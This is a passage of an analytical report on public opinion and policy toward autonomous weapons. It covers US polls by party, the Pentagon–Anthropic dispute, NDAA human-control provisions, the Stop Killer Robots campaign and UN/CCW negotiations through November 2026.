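The most detailed party figures come from *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF commissioned Morning Consult to interview 1,976 adults online on 25 February. If about a third belonged to each party, a gap between the parties of less than five or six points could easily be due to chance.

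| View | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before lethal force | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight | 75% | 77% | 73% |
| Very concerned about AI weapons that select and fire on targets without humans | 54% | 63% | 49% |
| Research AI-controlled weapons but do not deploy them | 49% | 54% | 44% |
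| Develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 16% | 35% |
| Tech companies have a responsibility to set limits on use, even if the government disagrees | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as autonomous weapons | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| Support emergency laws to make AI companies comply | 35% | 28% | 54% |
| Penalising Anthropic is overreach (people aware of the dispute) | 50% | 57% | 39% |

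The parties gave the same answer on the final decision to kill and nearly the same answer on reliability. They were 19 points apart on deployment and 26 points apart on emergency laws. The gap was wider on questions about a weapon than on questions of principle, and widest on what the government may do to a company that objects.

More Republicans wanted to research autonomous weapons without deploying them (44%) than to deploy them (35%). In a separate question, 48% of Republicans thought the United States must develop such weapons to stay ahead of adversaries, while 34% wanted them banned as too dangerous and unethical. Among Democrats, 72% agreed that the country should research and develop AI-controlled weapons to understand and defend against them, even if it chose not to deploy them, as did 79% of Republicans.

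Among Republicans, 81% insisted that a human make the final decision and 35% favoured deployment, so at least 16% gave both answers. Those answers are consistent if respondents took an "AI-controlled weapon" to mean one that finds and tracks a target, then waits for a person to approve the shot. Part of the 19-point gap may therefore come from respondents picturing different weapons, but the poll cannot show how large that part is.

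The agreement on human control is also the easiest kind to get, because the question mentioned no trade-off. Opinion shifted when a question included one. Among Republicans, 65% thought companies had a responsibility to limit how others use their products, but only 43% sided with the companies when the alternative was full military access to ensure national security. The share of Democrats fell less, from 73% to 58%. Nobody asked respondents whether they would accept more American casualties, or a lost battle, to have a person approve every shot. Such a question might well divide the parties on human control too.

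Answers about surveillance, the other use that Anthropic refused, were similar. Among Democrats, 74% said that using AI to watch Americans without a warrant violates the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches, as did 71% of Republicans. But when asked whether AI-powered mass surveillance was too dangerous or necessary for safety, 63% of Democrats and only 45% of Republicans called it too dangerous.

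On this evidence, the parties differ mainly over who should enforce human control and how much military advantage to give up for it. They also differ somewhat over the weapons themselves: Democrats were 14 points more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about machines that fire without a human. Trust probably matters, but the published figures on it have no party breakdown. When asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 22% of all adults chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% the military and 14% AI companies, while 25% were not sure.

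### The sponsors and the March poll

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards, published a second Morning Consult poll, of 2,200 adults interviewed from 6 to 8 March. It found that 75% agreed that decisions to use lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI, and 76% were concerned that AI tools could enable unprecedented surveillance of citizens. In its release, the group gave no party split and referred to "American voters", although the sample was of adults.

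ARI had a direct interest in the result. Rocco discloses that ARI's president, Brad Carson, and its vice president of policy, Morgan Plummer, had signed the letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Carson used the poll to argue that oversight of autonomous weapons should be mandatory. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, had a less direct stake in the dispute, which concerned how far the government may dictate terms to a technology company. The phrase "threats and ultimatums" in the memo is not neutral, though it does not appear among the published questions. Both sponsors published results that helped Anthropic's case. A sponsor on the Pentagon's side might have asked whether a private company should be able to overrule elected leaders in wartime, and would probably have found more support for the government.

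In ITIF's poll, 79% agreed that a human should always make the final decision, while in ARI's, 75% agreed that decisions should involve human judgment. ARI's weaker condition would be expected to attract more agreement, but small differences in wording, or in how many people chose "don't know", could account for its slightly lower result. The polls provide no evidence that the Pentagon's action against Anthropic changed overall opinion much in either direction.

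### Whether voters followed their leaders

Most Americans could not have learned their view of human control from the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In February, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it, and only 12% had heard "a lot". Most Americans also opposed autonomous weapons in Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey and in the Ipsos poll of 2020–21, years before the dispute. Republicans were as attached to human control as Democrats, even though a Republican administration was threatening a company that had refused to supply autonomous weapons, which suggests that people were not simply copying their party's leaders.

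Opinions about the penalty look more like responses to cues from political leaders. Among Republicans who knew of the dispute, 44% called penalising Anthropic necessary for national security, 39% called it overreach and 16% were unsure. Democrats clearly leaned towards calling it overreach. Few people have strong feelings about the company, so a Republican who trusts President Trump on defence can answer by adopting his position. Republican support for air strikes on Syria rose by 64 points once the president ordering them was a Republican, so the 26-point gap on emergency laws could partly reflect loyalty to the sitting president. Asking the same question under a Democratic president would show how much of the gap is due to that loyalty.

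Party loyalty had limits, however, as almost as many informed Republicans criticised the penalty as defended it. The memo also gives figures apparently for the whole sample, in which 47% called the penalty overreach and 29% called it necessary. Among people aware of the dispute, the figures were 50% and 35%. Those people were thus a little more likely to hold either opinion, and the larger difference was in support for the government. Hearing about the dispute may have persuaded some people that the Pentagon was right, but people who follow the news also differ from those who don't, and one poll can't separate the two explanations.

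People therefore seem to have formed opinions on the principle first, and their opinions on the dispute probably followed party lines to some extent. Their views of the policy tools were even less settled, with 30% unsure about supply-chain designations and 20% about emergency laws. Those who were unsure are the most likely to adopt a party leader's view later.

### The rules that Senate Republicans accepted

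On 2 June 2026, Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, introduced a bill that would, among other things, ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Democratic senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly offered their own proposals, Kelly's with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Within days of Gillibrand's bill, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

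The proposal that went furthest was introduced on 8 June by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee and the defence spending panel. Two days later the Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the NDAA for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority had accepted text that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill. The draft also included substantial parts of Senator Kelly's bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force.

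The draft would require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or shut them down;
- include fail-safes that let a person take manual control;
- give controllers enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets;
- comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement, treaties and Pentagon policy.

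The draft would also put the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into statute, set criteria for testing, and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a ban that three Democrats and one Republican, Representative Ken Buck, had sought in 2023. The draft omits Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic bills.

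The same draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from the Pentagon, and it also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Both phrases allow a weapon that picks its own targets, because a commander can launch it and answer for what it hits without approving each shot. Most voters in both parties told Morning Consult that a human should always make the final decision.

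Democrats and Republicans on the committee thus agreed on a weaker standard than their voters did. Republicans may have accepted a Democratic text because it required little that the Pentagon had not already promised in principle. Democrats stood to gain a more durable rule, since the Pentagon can rewrite a directive whenever it likes but would need Congress to repeal a statute. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which would give lawmakers of either party a reason to want rules that the department cannot change alone.

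The supervision requirement might restrict weapons more than the language about judgment. Militaries want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, leaving nobody able to supervise the drone or call it off. A strict reading could rule out attacks after a drone loses contact, while a loose one would allow them if the weapon was built to let someone intervene when the link worked. Negotiators and Pentagon lawyers would have to settle which reading applies, and the difference matters more for weapons such as the Harpy than for the Phalanx, whose crew is on the same ship.

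Enforcement would also depend on funding for the Pentagon's testing office, which the draft makes responsible for checking that the systems work as expected in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

### Why the defence bill votes do not measure support for these rules

The House passed its version of the NDAA on 22 July by 216 to 212, according to the House Republican Cloakroom (2026). Six Democrats voted for the bill, and seven Republicans voted against it. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, gave the vote as 219 to 206, but other reports match the Cloakroom's count.

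Even a member who cared strongly about autonomous weapons could have voted for or against the House's 2027 defence bill for other reasons. The annual bill is usually bipartisan, but this one lost Democrats over its price and the war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*. Republican leaders also planned to merge it with a disputed measure on voter eligibility, as Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* reports. The House had attached provisions on carrying guns at military bases, health coverage for some gender-related treatments, and renaming the Department of Defense the Department of War.

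One of the House's additions does bear on the Anthropic dispute. Members voted to extend through 2031 the Defense Production Act, which lets a president order companies to put national defence work first. Morning Consult had asked voters about using this sort of emergency power against an AI company, and Republicans were nearly twice as likely as Democrats to support it. But members who voted for the extension may have been thinking of shells or ships rather than AI companies.

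The Senate's procedural vote would be an even more misleading measure of the parties' views on human control. On 14 July a motion to begin debating the committee's bill failed, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60. Democrats voted against it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Iran and the overall level of spending. Democrats had written the bill's rules on human control, but reading the result as a vote on those rules would suggest that Democrats opposed them and Republicans wanted them.

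A vote on a single question would be better evidence. The House can hold one even on small matters, and on the same day it voted 232 to 199 to ban speed cameras on military installations. The Coons-Reed language was part of the Senate draft's base text, so it needed no separate vote. That made it easier to pass through committee but left no record of which senators would defend it on its own. The ten or so San Francisco supervisors who had to vote on the city's deadly robots left a much clearer record of their positions.

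### The directive, the new command and the final bill in December 2026

The Pentagon's 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 ended by early September. The president's June order took a different approach from the Senate draft, which would make the directive's 2023 review a legal requirement. If the draft became law, the Pentagon could add to that review but not abolish it. Otherwise, it can loosen its own process without asking Congress. Tan argued in July that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update, not an overhaul, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If a statute left the term unclear, the people applying it would face the same disagreement.

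The administration has moved faster on the organisation that will use the weapons, the new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule dated 30 November for this work, which is called Project Agincourt. By the end of December, officials are to discuss with Congress the powers they want over purchasing and personnel. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. None of the milestones listed in the article concerns human control.

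Congress must authorise a new unified command by law, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The Senate committee's draft would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, so the two parties have not disagreed over whether the military should organise around these weapons.

The final NDAA was still unpublished on 4 December. Congressional leaders were adding export controls on AI chips to it and expected to release the text within days, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Both chambers had proposed ways of reporting AI failures, so some version of that provision is the most likely to survive. The detailed rules on supervision and target records came from the Senate committee, while the House text defers more to the Pentagon. The Center for American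 Progress, a progressive think tank, calls for robust safeguards in this year's act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century, so whatever wording the negotiators keep will very probably become law without either chamber having voted on it separately.

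## The campaign to ban killer robots and the talks at the United Nations

Anything Congress puts in its defence bill will bind only American forces. Since 2013, a coalition of campaign groups has sought a treaty to limit autonomous weapons in every country that joins it. At least 152 countries have voted for each of the UN General Assembly's resolutions on the subject, and 130 have said they want binding law, but no treaty exists. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only to "elaborate" some kind of instrument by 2028.

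### How the campaign began

In October 2012, campaigners met in New York to form a coalition against fully autonomous weapons. On 19 November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty against developing, producing or using such weapons. Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which allowed them subject to review. The campaigners launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013.

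Several founders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had already helped to win a ban on landmines. Jody Williams had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, and Mary Wareham, the new campaign's coordinator, had also worked on landmines. Another founder was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of roboticists, philosophers and other academics who had been warning about armed robots since 2009. Judging by Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey, the campaign's name has probably done more to get it into newspapers than to change minds.

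In May 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, urged governments to suspend work on the weapons until they had agreed on rules. France then proposed talks in the CCW, and the first took place in May 2014, only 18 months after *Losing Humanity* was published.

### What the bans on landmines and blinding lasers had

By a widely quoted estimate, landmines were killing or injuring about 26,000 people a year in the early 1990s, most of them civilians. Campaigners could show photographs of children who had lost legs years after a war ended. In May 1996, CCW members agreed on only modest limits on mines. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, responded that October by inviting willing governments to return to Ottawa and sign a full ban by the end of 1997. They negotiated it outside the CCW, in talks where no country had a veto, and 122 countries signed it that December.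 The United States, Russia and China did not sign.

Blinding lasers are the precedent for banning a weapon before armies use it widely. In October 1995, CCW members prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had pressed for the ban, but armies also gave up little, because it covers only lasers built to blind. Soldiers kept the ones they use to measure distances and guide bombs. The Pentagon, which had been developing lasers that could damage eyes, changed its policy shortly before the agreement.

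Campaigners against autonomous weapons have no comparable victims to point to, because a person killed by a drone that chose its own target has the same wounds as a person killed by a piloted one. They also have no single object to ban, as campaigners against mines did, because autonomy is a capability that many weapons can have and that an operator can sometimes switch on or off. The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer made both points in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* and argued that the campaign had copied its strategy from the earlier bans when autonomous weapons needed a different one.

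Autonomous weapons differ from landmines and blinding lasers mainly in their military value. By the 1990s many generals thought landmines were of limited use, and few had plans that depended on blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons could keep working despite jamming and react faster than a crew can. Armies that expect to need those abilities will resist a ban much harder.

The landmine ban itself has lost support since Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice that they would leave the treaty. They had accepted the humanitarian case for years but changed course when they judged that they might need the mines.

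### The campaign's arguments

The best-known argument is that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The laws of war require attackers to make that distinction, and to hold their fire if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. *Losing Humanity* gives the example of a frightened mother running after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human could recognise the game and the fear, but a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two armed figures.

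Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has long argued that machines might eventually behave better than soldiers, because a robot feels no panic or desire for revenge and does not need to shoot first to protect itself. The argument about civilians also applies poorly to some weapons, such as those that attack radars on warships, because they are unlikely to encounter civilians.

Another argument, set out by Human Rights Watch in *Mind the Gap* (2015), is that nobody could be held responsible. If an autonomous weapon killed a family by mistake, the machine could not stand trial. The commander who launched it would be guilty of a war crime only with some degree of intent or knowledge, and may have had good reason to expect it to work. The programmer may have written the software years earlier without intending any such harm. Relatives who sued the army or the manufacturer might run into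 legal immunity.

Governments that want the weapons reply that whoever launches one is responsible for what it hits, which is also the idea behind the Senate committee's phrase "ultimate human responsibility." That gives people someone to blame, but it does not guarantee that a court could convict that person. Ordinary weapons also malfunction without anyone committing a crime, so the problem is partly that unpunished mistakes could become routine if machines choose most targets.

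The remaining argument is that it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill, because a machine does not understand what a life is worth and its victim dies without anyone having considered whether that person should die. Both diplomats and campaigners use this argument. In November 2023, Egypt's representative told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

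### Which argument is strongest

Rosert and Sauer argued in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the campaign should put human dignity first. They objected to leading with civilian deaths because sensors and software improve, so an argument based on their failings may not last. An army whose drones killed fewer civilians than its pilots did could even claim a duty to use them. An argument from dignity would still apply to a machine that never made a mistake. It would also apply to enemy soldiers, whom the argument about civilians leaves out.

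Critics doubt that dignity separates these weapons from others. Like an autonomous weapon, an artillery crew that shells a position beyond a hill gives no thought to the individual people there. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that death by an autonomous weapon need not violate dignity more than death by a conventional one. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist, concluded in 2019 that autonomous weapons can be said to violate dignity but are not unique in this, and that campaigners could more usefully stress other objections.

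Rosert and Sauer could answer that the gunners at least know that they are killing and can refuse. This answer is strongest for weapons that search for people to attack, and much weaker when a commander knowingly sends an autonomous weapon against a particular trench.

The survey experiments support half of Rosert and Sauer's case. The argument about accuracy proved vulnerable, but most of the Americans surveyed did not see an autonomous drone as a special affront to dignity. The dignity argument may be the most durable but not the most persuasive, at least in that form. The plainer claim that machines should not be allowed to kill is more persuasive, and it was the most common reason opponents gave Ipsos.

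Diplomats have added a security argument that doesn't depend on accuracy or dignity. The 2025 General Assembly resolution lists the risks of an arms race, of wars starting more easily and of armed groups obtaining the weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Better targeting software would make some of these risks worse, because people would have more reason to buy or steal a more effective weapon.

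### The public conscience as a legal argument

In 1899, delegates at a peace conference in The Hague could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed the compromise that became the Martens Clause. It appeals to the laws of humanity and the public conscience, and later treaties repeat it in slightly different words.

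In *Heed the Call* (2018), Human Rights Watch used the Martens Clause to argue that autonomous weapons violate both the principles of humanity and the public conscience. As evidence of the public conscience, it cited the 2017 Ipsos poll and statements by governments, scientists and religious leaders. The campaign can therefore use a poll both to put pressure on politicians and to support a claim about what the law already requires.

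Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. Some read it as a reminder that customary law still applies when a treaty has a gap. Others use it to interpret unclear rules. On the boldest reading, a weapon can be unlawful simply because it offends the public conscience. The United States has told CCW meetings that the clause does not by itself prohibit any particular weapon.

The most relevant precedent is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges called the Martens Clause, which appeals to the public conscience, an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But they did not find a complete ban on nuclear weapons, even though people had feared these weapons for 50 years. Poll majorities are therefore unlikely to persuade a court to outlaw autonomous weapons.

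The Martens Clause also does not specify whose conscience counts, or how to measure it when opinion varies between countries and with the wording of the question. The clause gives diplomats a respectable reason to negotiate a treaty, and public opposition is relevant to that, but the clause is a poor substitute for a treaty.

### *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a nearly eight-minute film. In the film, an executive on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students. At the end, Russell warns that the technologies involved already exist.

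The film quickly passed two million views on YouTube. Campaigners also showed it in Geneva that month, at an event during the first meeting of the CCW's formal expert group. It is unclear whether the film changed public opinion. Opposition rose slightly between the first two Ipsos rounds, which were held before and after its release, but the rise has other likely causes. The diplomats who saw the film did not agree to negotiate.

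Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, attacked the film in *IEEE Spectrum* that December. He argued that its scenario is plausible only if governments mass-produce tiny drones for killing crowds, nobody has a defence against them, and terrorists can both get hold of them and organise very large attacks. He thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to fanciful. Russell and three colleagues from the institute replied in the same magazine that such weapons would be cheap enough for a few people to kill a great many, and that there were no good defences against swarms.

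The war in Ukraine has since supported parts of both positions. Governments now make small armed drones by the million, and these kill soldiers in large numbers. Defences have also appeared, some as simple as nets hung over roads, much as Scharre expected. Human pilots have flown most of the drones, and nobody has used a swarm to attack a parliament or a university.

*Slaughterbots* is most misleading about the remedy, because its villains are anonymous killers, while a treaty would bind governments. Russell's side could reply that a ban on mass production would make such weapons hard for terrorists to get, as the chemical weapons ban has done with nerve gas. That is reasonable for purpose-built weapons, but hobbyists and film crews also buy many of the parts used in a small armed drone.

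### Libya and Ukraine

Until 2021, campaigners were mostly warning about weapons that no army was known to have used against people. The UN panel's report on Libya seemed to describe such a use. The panel wrote that the Kargu-2 and similar weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. Journalists noticed the passage that May and speculated that an autonomous weapon had killed a person for the first time.

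The evidence was weaker than the headlines suggested. The panel did not say that the drones had killed anyone, and the Turkish manufacturer, STM, insisted that an operator must choose the target. Piloted and autonomous drones leave much the same wreckage, so investigators usually cannot tell from the scene which kind was used. This would also make a ban hard to enforce.

In Ukraine, manufacturers have responded to jamming with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the last stretch on its own. A drone with this software is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. Soldiers who keep losing drones to jamming have a strong reason to want software that also chooses the target.

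The war in Ukraine has made both sides of the argument more urgent. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the use of drones there and in other wars prompted new calls for a treaty. His article treats drones in general as autonomous weapons, although most have had pilots. According to ABC News, activists at the November 2026 conference said that armed drones had struck targets independently in a few cases but that armies had not yet deployed such weapons widely.

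Countries close to the fighting have been more cautious about limits. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution. By 2025, only Poland of these was still abstaining. A government that fears invasion can share the campaign's moral worries and still hesitate to give up a weapon that might help it hold out against a larger army.

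### Talks by consensus in Geneva

CCW members held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons. At a review conference in December 2021, members again failed to agree to start negotiations. In 2023 they told the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding.

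The Dutch chair of the group then circulated successive drafts known as the rolling text. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on that basis. A year later the number was 76, of which 70 were CCW members, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research is the campaign's monitoring project, but it lists the countries and their statements, so others can check its count. The 70 members make up 55% of the CCW, which would be enough to win an ordinary vote, but the CCW decides by consensus.

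Opponents of a legal instrument also took a large part in the drafting. Because the talks work by consensus, a determined minority can rewrite the text line by line. At the March 2026 session, 26 countries spoke five times or more. Thirteen supported a legal instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Russia spoke most often, and the United States was among the five most frequent speakers.

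In September 2026, the experts agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Campaigners thought Russia and the United States had badly weakened the text.

### Votes in the General Assembly

No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so supporters of a treaty took the subject there in 2023. Austria introduced the 2025 text with 30 co-sponsors. Each resolution goes to the First Committee, usually in early November, and then to the full Assembly in December.

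| Year | Committee vote (for–against–abstaining) | Assembly vote | Against in the Assembly | Main step in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | Asked the Secretary-General to report on the weapons |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Set up talks in New York open to every country |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Urged CCW members to finish their text "with a view to future negotiations" |

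The 2023 totals come from the committee's record and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists that year's opponents. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) gives the 2024 committee vote. The Assembly's 2024 and 2025 votes come from United Nations records, with the 2025 vote in *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

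Votes in favour in the Assembly rose from 152 to 166 in a year, mostly because more countries voted. In 2023, ten fewer countries cast a vote in the Assembly than in the committee. The committee votes are a better guide to the trend, and they show broad, flat support, with 164, 161 and 156 in favour of the first three resolutions. The committee approved a fourth on 29 October 2026 with 163 in favour, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

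The important change was in the United States, which voted for the first resolution under President Biden (Arab News, *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2023) and against the third under President Trump. India opposed the 2023 resolution but neither opposed nor abstained in 2025. China has never voted against the resolutions in the Assembly, though it abstained in 2025.

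Many countries could vote for the resolutions because the texts required little of them. After the 2024 resolution, 96 countries attended the New York talks in May 2025. That autumn's resolution only encouraged countries to "conduct further exchanges" and did not set up another round of talks. Stop Killer Robots called it extremely disappointing that the resolution did not launch negotiations.

In the same session in 2025, the Assembly passed a firmer resolution with less support, demanding that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. France and the United Kingdom voted against it, although neither opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons.

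### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' mandate ran out in 2026, so CCW members had to decide what to do next at their review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called in 2023 for a binding agreement by 2026, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recorded at the time. In August 2026 he and the president of the Red Cross repeated their appeal and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

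Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol (a treaty attached to the CCW) by the end of that year. On 22 October, 50 countries, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. The next day Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

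Russia, the United States and Israel opposed any timetable for a binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The United States preferred to let each country impose its own controls in line with the laws of war. The United Kingdom did not join the 50 countries, and has argued in the past that existing law is enough. A delegate at the First Committee made a similar argument in 2023, saying that the answer lay in "the faithful implementation of existing obligations", according to a United Nations transcript.

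*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the week. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so the account of who objected to what relies partly on delegates' reports.

Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Delegates had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". Under a new sentence, the document would mainly clarify existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

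On Friday, supporters of a treaty made a series of concessions, including replacing the proposed protocol with an instrument that had both binding and non-binding parts. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used in his message to the conference. By half past three both phrases had been removed, and members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

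Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a ban, according to Swissinfo, as quoted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Ziegler also quotes the foreign ministry of Switzerland, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcoming a mandate to start drafting as a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result an achievement but acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty.

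Løvold's description of the result as a defeat for the majority is closer to the truth than the optimistic reading, though the optimistic reading is partly right. Members have a mandate to draft an instrument by a set date for the first time, and in 2023 they had agreed only to formulate its elements. But the conference was supposed to settle whether the instrument would be binding, and Russia and the United States can each still refuse to make it so. Each can also refuse to adopt it in 2028.

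### Why the majority has no treaty

The CCW failed because it works by consensus, but supporters of a binding instrument can negotiate outside it. The 130 countries that say they want one outnumber the 122 that signed the landmine treaty in 1997. They could negotiate among themselves, as Axworthy's group did, or ask the General Assembly to hold talks decided by majority vote.

They have not done so because such a treaty would probably leave out the countries most likely to build the weapons. This happened with the nuclear ban treaty of 2017, which came out of talks set up by the General Assembly. By October 2025, 74 countries had joined it, none of them with nuclear weapons. Without Russia, the United States and Israel, a treaty on autonomous weapons would place the heaviest burden on members with modern armies, such as France and Germany. Both were willing to negotiate inside the CCW, where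 Russia would have had to accept the same rules, but that did not commit them to joining a treaty without Russia.

Campaigners answer that the landmine treaty changed behaviour well beyond its members. The United States never joined but largely stopped using mines, because the ban had made them disreputable. They argue that the same could happen with machines that seek out and attack people, and that even a treaty with few members would at least settle a definition. But stigma works less well against a feature that outsiders cannot see. Reporters could find and photograph a landmine, whereas a government accused of using an autonomous drone can say, as the Kargu-2's manufacturer did, that an operator was in control.

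Support also shrinks as the commitment grows. More than 160 countries will vote for a resolution expressing concern, 130 say they favour binding law, and 76 had agreed by September 2026 to negotiate on the existing draft. No one knows how many would sign a treaty that their most dangerous neighbour had rejected. Poland and the Baltic states probably would not, judging by their withdrawal from the treaty banning landmines.

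## When lawmakers act on public opinion

Most people in most countries polled by Ipsos oppose autonomous weapons, but their opposition has not led to a treaty or to strict laws in the countries that build them. In experiments, politicians and officials often shift towards the public's view when researchers tell them what it is, which suggests that they don't ignore the public when making decisions about force. Outside experiments, they may never learn what voters think about armed machines, and they rarely expect to lose votes over the issue.

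### Experiments on politicians, officials and officers

Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, described a hypothetical crisis to current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Ten armed terrorists had come through a tunnel near the Lebanese border to take hostages, and some had escaped back into Lebanon. The government was considering attacking their bases with special forces and planes, and security officials disagreed about it. A randomly chosen group read that the public strongly supported an attack, with more than 75% of voters in favor and citizens demonstrating and writing to their representatives. The other group read that the public opposed it just as strongly.

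Lawmakers were more willing to attack when the public was in favour. They also expected a government that defied the public to suffer serious political damage.

According to the study's *Supplementary Information*, the researchers had contact details for 288 current and former members, and 87 responded. With about 43 people in each group, support for the attack would have to differ by roughly 20 points to be clearly more than chance, so the experiment could detect only a large effect. About three-quarters of the respondents had left parliament and had no seat to lose, so their answers may reflect old habits, or a belief that the public ought to count, more than fear of the next election.

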